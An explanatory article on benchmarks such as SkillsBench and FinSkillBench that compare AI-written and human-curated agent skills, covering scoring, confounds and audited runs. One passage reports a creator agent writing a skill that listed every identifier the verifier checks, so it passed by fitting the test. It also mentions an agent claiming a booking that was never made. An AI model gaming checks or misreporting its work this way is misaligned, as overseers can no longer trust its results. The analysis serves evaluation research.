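# Do AI-written skills, code and training data improve AI models as much as human-written ones?

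## What is being compared, and how is it scored?

A language model is a program that has learned to predict and produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. Engineers can improve an AI system built on a language model by training the model further, which changes the weights, or by changing only the instructions, files and software around it. Both methods require written material, and until recently people wrote nearly all of it. Language models now write a good deal of it too. To test whether their version works as well as the human one, researchers swap one for the other and run the same tests.

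Many of those tests involve agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. It reads a file, runs a command and uses the output to choose the next step. The model itself only produces text. A program called the harness gives it the task and the tools, runs its commands and returns the results. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and the open-source OpenHands are both harnesses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" always measures the harness and the model together. The choice of harness can make a large difference. In *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model Claude Opus 4.7 completed 61.2% of the tasks in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands, with the same tasks and written procedures in both.

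A verifier is a program that checks whether the result is correct. For a task that ends in a spreadsheet, it might open the file and compare certain cells with known values. It checks what the agent produced, regardless of what the agent claimed. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying the flight is booked, but it succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

### Five kinds of material

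Skills, context files and agent programs do not change the model's weights. A skill is a folder with a written procedure for one type of task, such as filling in PDF forms. A context file, usually a text file named AGENTS.md, holds standing information about one code repository (the files of a software project). Kearns (2026) explains in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* that the format has no mandatory sections and that a typical file covers where the relevant code is, which commands to run and which files need special handling. According to the format's website, more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. The harness loads a context file at the start of every session, but the body of a skill is loaded only when the model opens it.

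An agent program is all or part of the harness, the code that determines which prompts the model receives, which tools it has, how many attempts it makes and how the system picks among its answers. A new skill, context file or agent program leaves the model's weights unchanged, so removing it restores the old behaviour.

Training data and training code change a model's weights. Training data are the examples a model learns from. Training code and methods are the programs and recipes that turn those examples into weights, including the learning algorithm and its settings. Testing them requires an extra stage. After a person or a model writes the data or code, engineers or agents have to train a model with it before that model can be tested. A fair comparison between authors has to use the same starting model and computing budget. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because a single bad example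 can't be deleted from the weights.

### What a skill looks like

A skill is a folder of instructions for an AI agent. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced the format on 16 October 2025 and compared writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new employee. The public standard, Agent Skills' *Specification*, requires only one file, SKILL.md, which has a short header followed by free text. The header must contain a name (at most 64 characters) and a description (at most 1,024 characters) of what the skill does and when to use it. The text can take any format, though the standard recommends step-by-step instructions, examples and common edge cases. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

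An invented skill, loosely modelled on Anthropic's PDF example, could look like this:

```
pdf-forms/
    SKILL.md
    forms.md
    scripts/list_fields.py

SKILL.md:
    ---
    name: pdf-forms
    description: Reads and fills PDF forms. Use when
      a task includes a PDF with blank fields.
    ---
    1. Run scripts/list_fields.py to list the fields.
    2. If the task requires filling them, read forms.md.
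    3. Save a new file and keep the original.
```

The agent reads a skill in stages. At startup, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the model's context, the text the model can see. This uses about 100 tokens per skill, with each token being roughly four characters of text. If the model judges from the description that a skill fits the task, it issues a command to read SKILL.md, which adds the whole body to the context. The standard recommends keeping the body under 5,000 tokens. The body can point to further files, which the model opens only when it needs them. In Anthropic's PDF skill, the instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, so the model doesn't load them for a task that only extracts text. Scripts can use even fewer tokens because the agent can run them without reading their code.

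A skill can therefore fail because its procedure is wrong or because its description is so vague that the model never opens the file. No compiler catches a vague description, because the model decides afresh each time whether to open the file (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026, *GitSkills*). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, examined 138,133 public skills and found that 52.3% gave no proper guidance on when to use them. They also ran a keyword search over the descriptions of 20,000 skills, using queries built from the skills' metadata. The search ranked the right skill first 88.5% of the time when its description was sound and 82.6% of the time when it was defective. In real harnesses the model chooses the skill, rather than a keyword search, so the size of that gap may differ.

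*SoK*, a survey of the field (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), defines "skill" more strictly, as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy that maps observations and history to actions, T is the condition for stopping, and R is an interface with a name, parameters and return values. The definition separates a skill from a tool (a single fixed operation), a plan (which serves one session) and a memory of past events (which records what happened rather than how to act). A SKILL.md file only partly meets this definition. Its description serves as C and its body as π, but the format has no field for when to stop or what to return, so an author who wants those has to write them into the body.

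### How far the format has spread, and who writes the skills

Anthropic made the format an open standard on 18 December 2025. That week, the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that the standard's homepage listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among the adopters, and that OpenAI had added skills to the documentation for Codex, its coding agent, by 20 December.

Public collections then grew very fast, though no two counts use the same method. *Agent Skills* (2026) counted 40,285 skills on a single marketplace on 5 February 2026. *Context Matters* (March 2026) counted 238,180 across several marketplaces and GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 in January and 2,014,000 in a later 2026 snapshot. They removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so a skill on both GitHub and a marketplace can count twice. In July, Destefanis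 and colleagues found 3,797,117 skill files on GitHub alone. About half were exact copies, which left 1,877,981 distinct texts. Their count may miss some files because GitHub's search does not cover every repository.

Who wrote these public skills is much less clear. Companies publish some of them. *@skills* (2026) lists 138 from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and 92 from Google. Zhang and colleagues found explicit marks of AI generation in at least 14.4% of their sample, and many generated files carry no mark, so a public skill may not be human-written. Some of that doubt extends to curated skills, which usually serve as the human version in comparisons. These are skills that the builders of a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) chose or wrote. In SkillsBench, contributors could draw on skills from public repositories, and the AI-text detector that the organisers describe ran on the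 task instructions.

Zhang and colleagues found that skills with an AI mark averaged 3.23 detected defects, against 2.34 for the others, and that 18.9% had a safety defect, such as a password left in the text, against 8.2%. They don't take this as proof that AI authors are worse, because careless people may be more likely to leave the mark in. The comparison is also about form, and a redundant heading counts as a defect just as a leaked password does. Finding out whether agents do worse with the marked files would require running agents with them.

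### Three questions that are easy to merge

In an invented example, an agent completes 40% of a set of tasks with no skill, 48% with a skill that a model wrote and 55% with a skill that a person wrote. The AI-written skill beats no skill by 8 percentage points but trails the human-written one by 7, so it would be true to report either that AI-written skills work or that they fall short of human-written ones.

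Neither number shows whether the skill helps the model that wrote it or a different one. If a model does better with a skill it wrote itself, that is evidence about whether models can improve themselves. If a strong model writes a skill for a weak one, the gain may come entirely from knowledge the strong model already had. That can be a cheap way to improve a small model, but it doesn't improve the strong one.

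An experiment can only answer the questions for which it has the right conditions. Li and colleagues ran every task without skills and with curated skills, and for three combinations of model and harness they added a third condition, in which the model first wrote its own skills and then worked in a fresh session with only those. If r_A, r_B and r_C are the scores without skills, with curated skills and with self-written skills, the two gains are

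$$\Delta_{\text{curated}} = r_B - r_A, \qquad \Delta_{\text{self}} = r_C - r_A.$$

Both use the same baseline of no skills. The difference r_C − r_B compares the skill authors, and a positive Δ_self alone would not show whose skills help more. Each model used only its own skills, so the design does not test how well those skills would work for another model.

### Pass rate and normalized gain

The pass rate is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. Since a model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, researchers repeat each task and count every attempt as a trial. SkillsBench has 87 tasks and aims for three trials of each per condition, every one in a fresh copy of the same software environment. Li and colleagues average the trials within each task and then average over the tasks. For N tasks with k trials each, where x_ij is 1 if trial j of task i passes and 0 if it fails,

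$$\text{pass} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} x_{ij}.$$

There is no partial credit in this figure: an output that satisfies nine checks out of ten scores zero.

Other ways of counting the same trials give very different numbers. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of single attempts will pass all of three independent attempts about 42% of the time (0.75³). By the same arithmetic, it will pass at least one of the three about 98% of the time. Scores from a study that reports the best of several attempts are therefore not comparable with scores from one that reports the average.

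The simplest measure of what a skill adds is the pass rate with it minus the pass rate without it, in percentage points (pp). With Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, curated skills raised the pass rate from 43.0% to 61.2%, a gain of 18.2 pp. This is also a relative rise of 42% (18.2 / 43.0), so a reader could mistake "42% better" for a gain of 42 pp.

Percentage points have a drawback of their own. An agent that starts at 80% cannot gain more than 20, while one that starts at 20% has 80 to gain. Li and colleagues therefore also report the normalized gain, which they take from physics teaching, where Richard Hake used it in 1998 to compare courses by their students' scores on mechanics tests:

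$$g = \frac{\text{pass}_{\text{with}} - \text{pass}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{pass}_{\text{without}}}$$

The denominator is the room left for improvement. In the Claude Code case, the agent failed 57.0% of the time without skills, so g = 18.2 / 57.0 = 31.9%, which means the skills closed 31.9% of the gap to a perfect score.

Percentage-point gain and normalized gain can rank the same results in opposite orders. In OpenHands, curated skills raised the small model MiniMax M2.7 from 18.1% to 34.9% and the much stronger GPT-5.5 from 51.5% to 67.3%. MiniMax gained more points (16.8 against 15.8), but GPT-5.5 had the higher normalized gain (32.6% against 20.5%) because it had less room to improve.

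Normalized gain is misleading near the top of the scale and when scores fall. A rise from 95% to 97% gives g = 40%, and a drop from 90% to 80% gives g = −100%, though the agent still passes four tasks in five. Added material sometimes makes an agent worse, and percentage points are the safer unit for those cases.

Small differences are somewhat unreliable in either unit. With 87 tasks, one task that goes from always failing to always passing raises the pass rate by 1.1 percentage points, so a two-point lead for human or AI authors could come from a couple of tasks.

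## Do skills that a model writes just before a task match human-written ones?

A one-pass skill is one that a model writes before a task, with no testing or revision. These skills did not match curated ones on either SkillsBench or FinSkillBench, a newer benchmark on investment tasks. Curated skills raised the average score a lot on both, while one-pass skills left it roughly unchanged or lowered it. It is less clear whether the models wrote bad skills, because both benchmarks also put one-pass skills at a disadvantage unrelated to who wrote them.

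### The first SkillsBench result

The first edition of SkillsBench, from February 2026, had 86 tasks. Li and colleagues evaluated 84 of them, excluding one that needed a graphics processor and one whose verifier kept timing out. They tested seven configurations, each consisting of one model in one harness. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, a gain of 16.2 percentage points when calculated from unrounded figures. Every configuration gained at least 13.6 points.

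In the test of one-pass skills, an instruction at the end of each task told the agent to work out what knowledge the task needed, write one to five short skill documents, save them, and then use them to solve the task. This all happened in a single session, so the model still had its analysis in context when it started on the task. The test covered only five of the seven configurations because Gemini CLI, Google's harness, did not support the procedure. The average change was −1.3 percentage points.

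Over the five non-Gemini configurations, the average was 22.3% without skills and 21.0% with one-pass skills, a loss of 1.3 pp. The published averages show a larger loss of 3.3 pp because the published baseline, 24.3%, also includes the two Gemini configurations, while the 21.0% doesn't. Curated skills gained 16.5 pp over the same five configurations, so they still did much better than one-pass skills.

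A loss of 1.3 pp is close to zero. Individual results ranged from +1.4 pp for Claude Opus 4.6 to −5.6 pp for GPT-5.2, and each score has a 95% margin of error of roughly two to four points. Only GPT-5.2's loss is larger than the combined margin for its two scores (about 5.1 points, assuming the scores are independent). The other four models showed no measurable effect. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless cite the result as evidence that self-written skills make agents worse, which they attribute to incorrect or overly specific heuristics in the skills.

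Li and colleagues found two recurring faults in the records of the runs. Some skills were too vague to help, such as advice to use pandas, a Python library for data tables, without saying which functions to call. On manufacturing and finance tasks, models often failed to identify the need for specialist knowledge. These faults would explain why the skills didn't help, but not why they would lower performance.

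Time may be a factor. Timeouts made up 19.9% of failures with one-pass skills and 16.1% without any skills, and Li and colleagues suggest that agents spent the extra time writing and then trying to use their own documents. Part of that rise may come from the mix of models, though, because the figure without skills includes the Gemini models, for which timeouts made up only 9–10% of failures, and the one-pass figure doesn't.

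### The revised test

By mid-2026, Li and colleagues had revised the benchmark to 87 tasks and 18 configurations, mostly with newer models. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points, about the same as before. One-pass skills, which they tested on three configurations, did far worse than in February.

| Edition | Model | No skills | One-pass skills | Curated skills |
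|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0% | 21.6% (−0.4 pp) | 45.3% (+23.3 pp) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6% | 32.0% (+1.4 pp) | 44.5% (+13.9 pp) |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 15.2% (−2.1 pp) | 31.8% (+14.5 pp) |
| February 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 11.0% (0.0 pp) | 27.7% (+16.7 pp) |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 30.6% | 25.0% (−5.6 pp) | 44.7% (+14.1 pp) |
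| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% (−8.1 pp) | 61.2% (+18.2 pp) |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% (−11.3 pp) | 66.5% (+19.7 pp) |
| Mid-2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% (−11.5 pp) | 60.8% (+24.8 pp) |

The Claude models ran in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI.

The one-pass column is not evidence that newer models write worse skills, because no model appears in both editions and the set of tasks changed. The procedure also changed, since the revision has models write the skill in one session and solve the task in another.

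The writing agent, or creator, gets the task's instructions and files with the curated skills removed. Its only skill is Anthropic's skill-creator, a guide to writing skills. Under its prompt, it must explore the environment only as much as necessary, must not solve the task directly, and must save one or more complete skill folders, which Li and colleagues call packs. After that session ends, a fresh agent, the solver, gets the ordinary task instruction and the new packs in place of the curated skills. It can't see the creator's reasoning, and it has to discover the packs for itself because the task instruction doesn't mention skills.

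This is a stricter test than February's. An agent that writes a poor skill and then solves the task in the same session still has everything it worked out while writing. In the revision, the solver gets only what the creator wrote down, and only if it opens the file. People who share skills face the same conditions, so the stricter test is arguably more realistic. However, a lower score on it doesn't show that models got worse at writing.

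Li and colleagues also ran the procedure in two ways. In Claude Code, the creator and solver worked one after the other in the same sandbox (an isolated copy of the software environment), with new packs for every trial. For Codex and Gemini CLI, they generated the packs once per task and reused them in all three trials, so one bad pack could spoil three results. In the Claude Code runs, the model also worked at a higher effort setting than in its baseline runs. Higher effort would normally help, so it's an unlikely cause of the 8.1 pp loss.

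### What went wrong in individual runs

Li and colleagues audited twelve solver runs, covering ten combinations of task and configuration, to find out why the one-pass scores were so low. They mostly picked cases where the scores differed sharply between conditions, so the audit can show which kinds of failure occurred but not how common they were.

In ten of twelve audited runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, the solver never listed, opened or mentioned the generated packs. With curated skills, agents opened at least one in 99.2% of trials in Codex, 90.4% in Gemini CLI and 68.2% in Claude Code. Since the same model in the same harness opened curated skills far more often than generated ones, the most likely explanation is a fault in how the packs reached the solver, though weak descriptions may have contributed. The evidence for Gemini CLI is less direct because its records omit tool output,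 and Li and colleagues had to infer from the agent's behaviour that it hadn't found the packs.

The problem in Claude Code was that writing the skill and solving the task shared one run. One task, threejs-to-obj, requires converting a 3D object to a different file format. The creator produced a correct file and checked it, but it had been told not to solve the task, so it left the file in a temporary folder and began writing the skill. The logs end with that write still pending, and the solver never produced anything. Claude Code passes this task both with curated skills and with none. The failure is not evidence about the quality of the skill.

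In two other cases, the problem was the content of the generated skill. The task 3d-scan-calc asks for the mass of a part from a 3D scan file. A "critical gotcha" in the generated skill was that the coordinates were in millimetres, and its script applied a conversion factor of 1,000. Both solver runs used the script without question and got a mass that was wrong by three orders of magnitude, though every other step was correct. The curated skill warns that no conversion is needed. On radar-vital-signs, the curated skill runs several checks on its result. The generated skill instead has a single script, whose limits were too loose to flag its own implausible output.

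The unit error is the audit's clearest example of a confident mistake, but a later change to the benchmark weakens it as evidence. Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the verifier for 3d-scan-calc to also accept the millimetre reading, so the same answer would presumably pass today.

One-pass skills also had a large win that was due to leakage, meaning that information about the test's answers or checks had got into the material under test. On fix-visual-stability, where the agent has to stop a web page's layout from jumping about, Claude Code passed every trial with its own skill and none with the curated one. The creator had written the skill inside the environment that the verifier would grade. The skill named the faulty components, listed every identifier that the verifier checks for and gave an order for the fixes, so it would be no use on another website.

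### Do these causes add up to a drop of 11 points?

If the model never opens a skill pack, its score should be the same as without skills. Unread packs can therefore explain why one-pass skills didn't help in Codex and Gemini CLI, but not a drop in score.

Some arithmetic shows how little room they leave. Let b be the pass rate without skills, u the share of trials in which the solver never opens the pack, and s the pass rate in the other trials. If the unread trials score b on average, then

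$$\text{drop} = (1-u)(b-s) \le (1-u)\,b.$$

If the audit's ten in twelve held for all the trials, the drop could be at most 46.8 / 6 = 7.8 pp in Codex and 36.0 / 6 = 6.0 pp in Gemini CLI, even if every trial with an opened pack failed (s = 0). The actual drops were 11.3 and 11.5 pp. Even with that failure rate, solvers would have had to open packs in at least 24% of the Codex trials and 32% of the Gemini CLI trials to produce drops that large.

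This calculation assumes that solvers opened packs on tasks of average difficulty. If they opened them mainly on easy tasks, where scores could fall further, a smaller share would be enough. The audited runs weren't a random sample, so the true share of unread packs could be well below ten in twelve. Still, unread packs, the audit's most common finding, account for none of the drop.

Skill-writing that uses up the run also doesn't explain the losses in Codex and Gemini CLI, because their packs already existed when the solver started. These two configurations lost more than Claude Code did. Either the packs that solvers did open were very harmful, or the one-pass runs differed from the baseline runs in some way unrelated to skills. Running the same solver sessions with an empty or irrelevant pack would show which explanation is right. Li and colleagues list controls with random or irrelevant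 text as future work.

Too few trials are missing to explain the losses with one-pass skills. Each configuration should have had 261 trials (87 tasks, three times each), and 3, 3 and 8 are missing for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. If every missing trial had passed, the scores would rise by at most 1.1, 1.1 and 3.1 pp, leaving losses of about 7.0, 10.2 and 8.4 pp. The changed verifier affects one task, worth at most another 1.1 pp. With the maximum correction for both, the losses are about 5.8, 9.0 and 7.3 pp. Li and colleagues say that some of the zeros are measurement artefacts and give 3d-scan-calc as their example, so there may be others.

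Chance is a somewhat more plausible explanation for the drop in Claude Code. By the binomial formula that Li and colleagues use for their main results, the margin of error on a difference between two of these scores is about 8 percentage points. Claude Code's loss of 8.1 points is roughly equal to that margin, and the other two losses are larger. Scores fell in all three configurations, which makes chance alone unlikely. The drop is therefore probably real, but its cause is unknown, so it's a poor measure of how well models write skills.

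### A second test, on investment tasks

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) ran a similar comparison in investment management. Its 12 types of task cover building portfolios, managing risk and analysing company accounts, and all use data on 30 large American companies. Nine models attempted 660 tasks once in each of three conditions, for a total of 17,820 runs. The score for each run goes from 0 to 1 and usually allows partial credit, so it isn't a pass rate like the one in SkillsBench.

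With one-pass skills, the agent had to write one to three skill documents, load them and then solve the task within 12 turns (rounds of output and tool use). This is close to the single-session procedure of February's SkillsBench. Bek and colleagues leave the model Phi-4 out of their main averages because it scored zero on everything.

| Condition | Mean score | Median tokens | Median time | Mean turns |
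|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 0.366 | 19,952 | 59.8 s | 7.46 |
| Curated skills | 0.528 | 22,546 | 49.8 s | 7.30 |
| One-pass skills | 0.371 | 40,034 | 76.8 s | 9.29 |

Curated skills improved results by 0.162 (95% interval 0.152 to 0.171). One-pass skills, which the models wrote themselves, improved them by 0.005 (−0.002 to 0.011). The median run with one-pass skills used twice as many tokens and took 28% longer than with no skills. Four of the eight models did slightly better with their own skills and four did slightly worse. The only clear gain from one-pass skills was 0.034, in risk management.

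Agents here loaded their own skills in 97.7% of runs, unlike in the SkillsBench audit, but the average hardly changed. February's SkillsBench, which also used a single session, found much the same. Large losses have appeared only in the test where agents wrote skills in one session and solved tasks in another, which is another reason to suspect that test's set-up.

FinSkillBench has a serious confound of its own. The curated skills came with working Python scripts, including a portfolio optimiser, and only agents in the curated condition had the tool that runs them. Bek and colleagues describe the tools as the same in every condition, but their own list of tools shows otherwise. An agent with one-pass skills could write down the method for finding an optimal portfolio but had no way to run it. The calculation involves a table of 900 numbers, so a language model can't reasonably be expected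 to do it by writing text.

The results by task fit this explanation. On unconstrained portfolio optimisation, the score was 0.247 without skills, 0.236 with one-pass skills and 0.719 with curated ones. A fairer comparison is a task that needs no calculation, where the agent turns a client's written requirements into settings for an optimiser. The score there was 0.803 without skills, 0.831 with one-pass skills and 0.872 with curated ones. Curated skills therefore beat one-pass skills by only 0.041, compared with 0.483 on the optimisation task. On extracting standard figures from company filings, curated skills made almost no difference (0.678 against 0.681 without skills), and one-pass skills scored lower, at 0.638.

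Bek and colleagues attribute the one-pass result to the strict conditions. The agent has to guess what will be useful, write it up, read it back and finish within 12 turns, and nobody checks the instructions. They also repeated their study in another harness, Hermes Agent, where curated skills raised the mean from 0.354 to 0.679. That run had no one-pass condition, so it supports the value of curated skills plus scripts but provides no evidence on whether it matters who writes them.

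### What the useful curated skills had in common

Li and colleagues took the curated skills in SkillsBench from the top quarter of public skills on their quality scale, and reviewers checked them for errors. The organisers also rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The gain of 16.6 pp is therefore what good skills add on tasks where skills matter. The one-pass skills were first drafts that nobody had sorted or corrected, so the comparison is partly between edited and unedited work.

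The gains also varied by field. In the revised edition, they were largest in natural science (+28.8 pp) and smallest in mathematics and operations research (+9.7 pp) and software engineering (+11.6 pp). Li and colleagues suggest that models have more to gain in some fields because they saw less of the specialised procedures during training. This is plausible, but they don't test it. The February edition reported some larger gains, such as +51.9 pp for healthcare, but that figure came from only two tasks.

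One of the biggest gains was on flood-risk-analysis, a task in which agents identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they passed 1.9% of the time. The curated skill specified the log-Pearson type III distribution, which the US Geological Survey uses, and gave the exact function calls. With the skill, the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

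Li and colleagues looked for common features in the ten skills with the largest gains, and found five:

- a ready-made script with sensible default settings, where a weaker skill would only describe the algorithm
- the name of the right data source, with any quirks in reading it
- the exact file format that the verifier inspects
- the property of the result that the verifier tests
- a description specific enough for the agent to match it to the task at first sight

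Two of these depend on knowing what the verifier checks. A model that writes a skill before anyone has attempted the task can only guess what the verifier checks, however well it writes. This also raises the question of how much the people who wrote the curated skills knew about the tests.

Skills helped less when a task had four or more of them or when they were very long. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 pp, those with two or three gained 19.0 pp, and those with four or more gained 10.1 pp. The longest skills added 0.7 pp, compared with 14.5 to 21.5 pp for the other lengths. I wouldn't rely on the exact ranking by length, because "detailed" skills helped more than "standard" ones in the February version but less in the revision, and the longest group covers only five tasks. Lengths also weren't assigned at random, so tasks with long skills may differ from the others in other ways.

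Agents also scored lower with curated skills than without them on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drops were 7.4 pp, on a task about scheduling exams and another about detecting stolen data in network traffic. Each task had three trials in each of 18 configurations, so a 7.4 pp drop is four fewer passes out of 54, which could easily be chance. In the benchmark's February edition, agents scored lower with curated skills on 16 of 84 tasks, and at least one of those drops was too large to dismiss as chance. Scores fell by 39.3 pp on a task about merging the product categories of several online shops. The revised benchmark no longer includes that task.

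Li and colleagues identified three ways a sound skill can hurt performance, based on the records of the runs. It can lead the agent to follow a complicated procedure when a simple one would do, replace an approach the model already handles well, or require a tool the agent can't debug when it breaks. They trace all three to skills that prescribe a single correct method without specifying when it applies or providing a simpler fallback. The generated skill for 3d-scan-calc had the same weakness, since it hard-coded the unit conversion in a script and gave the solver no way to check whether the file needed converting.

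## How can a comparison between human and machine authors go wrong?

A fair test of authorship changes only who wrote the material. Both versions need the same model and harness, length, budget of time and computing, access to the verifier, and route to the agent. Neither author should have seen the test tasks, and the researchers have to know who the authors were. SkillsBench comes close to matching the model and harness but misses most of the other conditions. That does little harm to its main result, because its organisers set out to measure whether skills help, but it matters a lot for anyone who reads the gap between curated and one-pass skills as a gap between people and models.

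### Authors who know the test task

A skill fits a task best when its author writes it with that task in mind. *SkillsBench Review*, from the newsletter Evaluating Evals, found this kind of fit in the benchmark's first edition. The contributor guide told people to submit a folder of skills with their task, and every skill file that the reviewers examined came from the task's author. One task, sec-financial-report, asks agents to compare hedge funds' holdings across two quarters. Its skill included a script for comparing holdings "from 2025-q2 to 2025-q3", the same two quarters as the task. The reviewers acknowledge that the script doesn't contain the answer, but it saves the agent some of the work. In the revised edition, curated skills raised the pass rate on this task from 0% to 68.5%.

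Li and colleagues instead say that contributors wrote the skills independently of the benchmark, from public repositories or earlier work in their field. An automated agent also checks each submission for leakage. The rules forbid file names, constants and other values from the task, expected outputs, and exact commands that solve it. The two quarters should have counted against the skill under those rules, so either the check missed them or the rules became stricter later.

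Both accounts can be partly right. Uploading a file doesn't prove that the uploader wrote it, and a contributor may have had a skill first and built a task around it. The skill would then fit the task just as closely, and a search for leaked answers wouldn't detect the fit. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a task about counting flood days at river stations. The task's three skills contain instructions for downloading the water levels, the exact address of the flood thresholds and the code for counting the days. None includes the answer, but together they come close to a full solution.

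Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the tasks in *SWE-Skills-Bench* from the skills instead. They paired each of 98 public software engineering skills with a real repository. A model used each skill's text to write ten requirements and tests to check them. Four combinations of model and harness attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without, giving 3,920 pairs of attempts. The average share of checks passed was 76.6% without the skill and 76.9% with it.

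That gain is tiny compared with the 16.6 points in SkillsBench, even though every requirement came from the skill under test. This may be partly because agents already passed most checks without help. The requirements also listed the files to change and the conditions for success, so a skill had less to add. But general skills can also conflict with a specific task. One public skill's template put workflow files in .github/workflows, while the task named a folder called ci. An agent with the skill followed the template and failed 14 of 16 checks, but it passed all 16 without the skill. An author who had seen the task would have used the ci folder.

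### Feedback and selection

In SkillsBench's one-pass test, both the human contributors and the model saw the task, but the humans had an advantage because they also had access to the verifier. Contributors had to supply a reference solution and the verifier with each task, and to try an agent with and without the skills before submitting. Maintainers then ran several agents themselves and could ask for changes. A curated skill may therefore have gone through several rounds of testing, while a one-pass skill had none. It would be fairer to compare curated skills with skills that a model revises using verifier feedback.

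The selection of skills and tasks biases the comparison further. The curated skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the organisers' quality scale, against 6.2 for public skills in general. The organisers also rejected tasks on which skills made no difference, which can create a gap between two equally good authors. Suppose a person's skills add 20 points on a random half of the tasks and nothing on the rest, and a model's skills do the same on a random half chosen independently. Both average 10 points. If the organisers keep only the tasks where the person's skills helped, the person's average rises to 20 and the model's stays at 10.

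A fair test would choose its tasks before seeing any results with skills, or choose them using skills that neither side wrote.

### Unknown authors

The curated skills in SkillsBench may not all be human-written. The AI-text detector screened the task instructions, and the organisers' statement that the released set is 100% human-authored also refers to those instructions. Reviewers reject AI-generated data, but the criteria for skills are that they be correct, useful for similar tasks and free of leaked answers. A skill drafted by a model could meet all of these criteria. Even for the instructions, contributors can use a model to help with the wording as long as a person is responsible for the final version.

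"Curated" therefore means that people chose and checked the text. If models drafted some of it, the benchmark counts their work as human, and the true gap between unaided people and models could be smaller or larger than the measured one. Running the detector on the skills would help only a little, because its result is a guess and a skill can be largely code. A record of how each author worked would be better evidence.

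The same doubt applies to studies of public skills, because many of these skills carry marks of AI generation. The flat average in SWE-Skills-Bench doesn't show how well human-written skills work, since nobody established who wrote the 98 skills. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes only what each of its skills is for, because collaborators own several of them, so outsiders can't inspect the text.

### How the skill reaches the agent

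Two identical skills can get different scores if the agent reads one and ignores the other. Liu and colleagues measured this with 84 SkillsBench tasks and a collection of 34,198 public skills. In the first condition, they told the agent to load the curated skills. In the second, they let it decide whether to load them. In the third and fourth, they made it search the public collection, first with the curated skills added and then without them. They ran each model in its own harness, three times per task in each condition.

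| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, agent must load them | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, agent decides | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Search, curated skills in the collection | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Search, public skills only | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

The first two rows use the same skills. Letting the agent choose whether to load them lowered Claude's score by 4.2 points and Qwen's by 9.6, but made no real difference to Kimi's. If a researcher forced Qwen to load a person's skill but left a model's skill in a folder, the person's skill would appear almost 10 points better even if the two texts were identical. SkillsBench may have had a milder form of this problem, since agents opened curated skills far more often than generated ones.

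Models do worse when the folder contains other skills. When Liu and colleagues added unneeded skills to bring the total to five, Claude's score fell to 43.5%, and the share of runs in which it loaded every curated skill fell from 49% to 31%. Similar skills are especially hard to tell apart. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), a program that ranks skills by how closely their descriptions match the task put the right one first 97.7% of the time among five random candidates, but only 70.5% among five similar ones and 53.4% among 100 similar ones. Putting the human and machine versions of a skill in one folder would create this problem, so each version needs its own run.

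Other studies also found that models score lower when skills have to be searched for than when the right ones are supplied. *SkillNet* (2026) reports this for agents searching a library of more than 2,000 skills, with the largest drops on hard tasks. In tests of *SkillFlow* (2025), a search system for skills, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 6.7% of attempts with no skills, 17.4% with skills the system found and 30.3% with SkillsBench's own skills.

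A score after a search depends on whether the agent found a skill, opened it and could apply it to the task, so none of these drops shows that public skills are badly written. SkillBuffBench partly separates these factors by running each task with no skill, with skills a person selected, and with a library from which the harness selects. The task prompt is the same each time and names no skill. Han and colleagues avoid the problem by loading the skill with a direct command at the start of the prompt, so unread skills can't explain their flat average.

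### The same model in the same harness

Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points from curated skills in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands. If a study tested human-written skills in one harness and AI-written skills in the other, this difference could look like an effect of authorship. The choice of model matters too. Li and colleagues note that Anthropic trained Claude models with knowledge of the skill format, which may help them use any skill, whoever wrote it.

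Han and colleagues found that, with the same model, Kimi K2.6, 40 of their 98 skills helped in one harness and hurt in the other. This isn't strong evidence that harnesses decide which skills work, because chance could produce the same result. If no skill had any effect, the measured differences would be random, and up to half of the skills would appear to help in one harness and hurt in the other.

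A better example is their skill for Vitest, a testing tool. Without the skill, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex installed the necessary software for only four of the ten requirements. With it, the agent did so for all ten, and its score rose by 41.3 points. The other three combinations installed the software nine or ten times out of ten even without the skill, and their scores changed by between −9.5 and +8.0 points. The skill was valuable only to an agent that would otherwise have skipped the step. An author who tests drafts on one agent may leave out an instruction that this agent doesn't need but another might.

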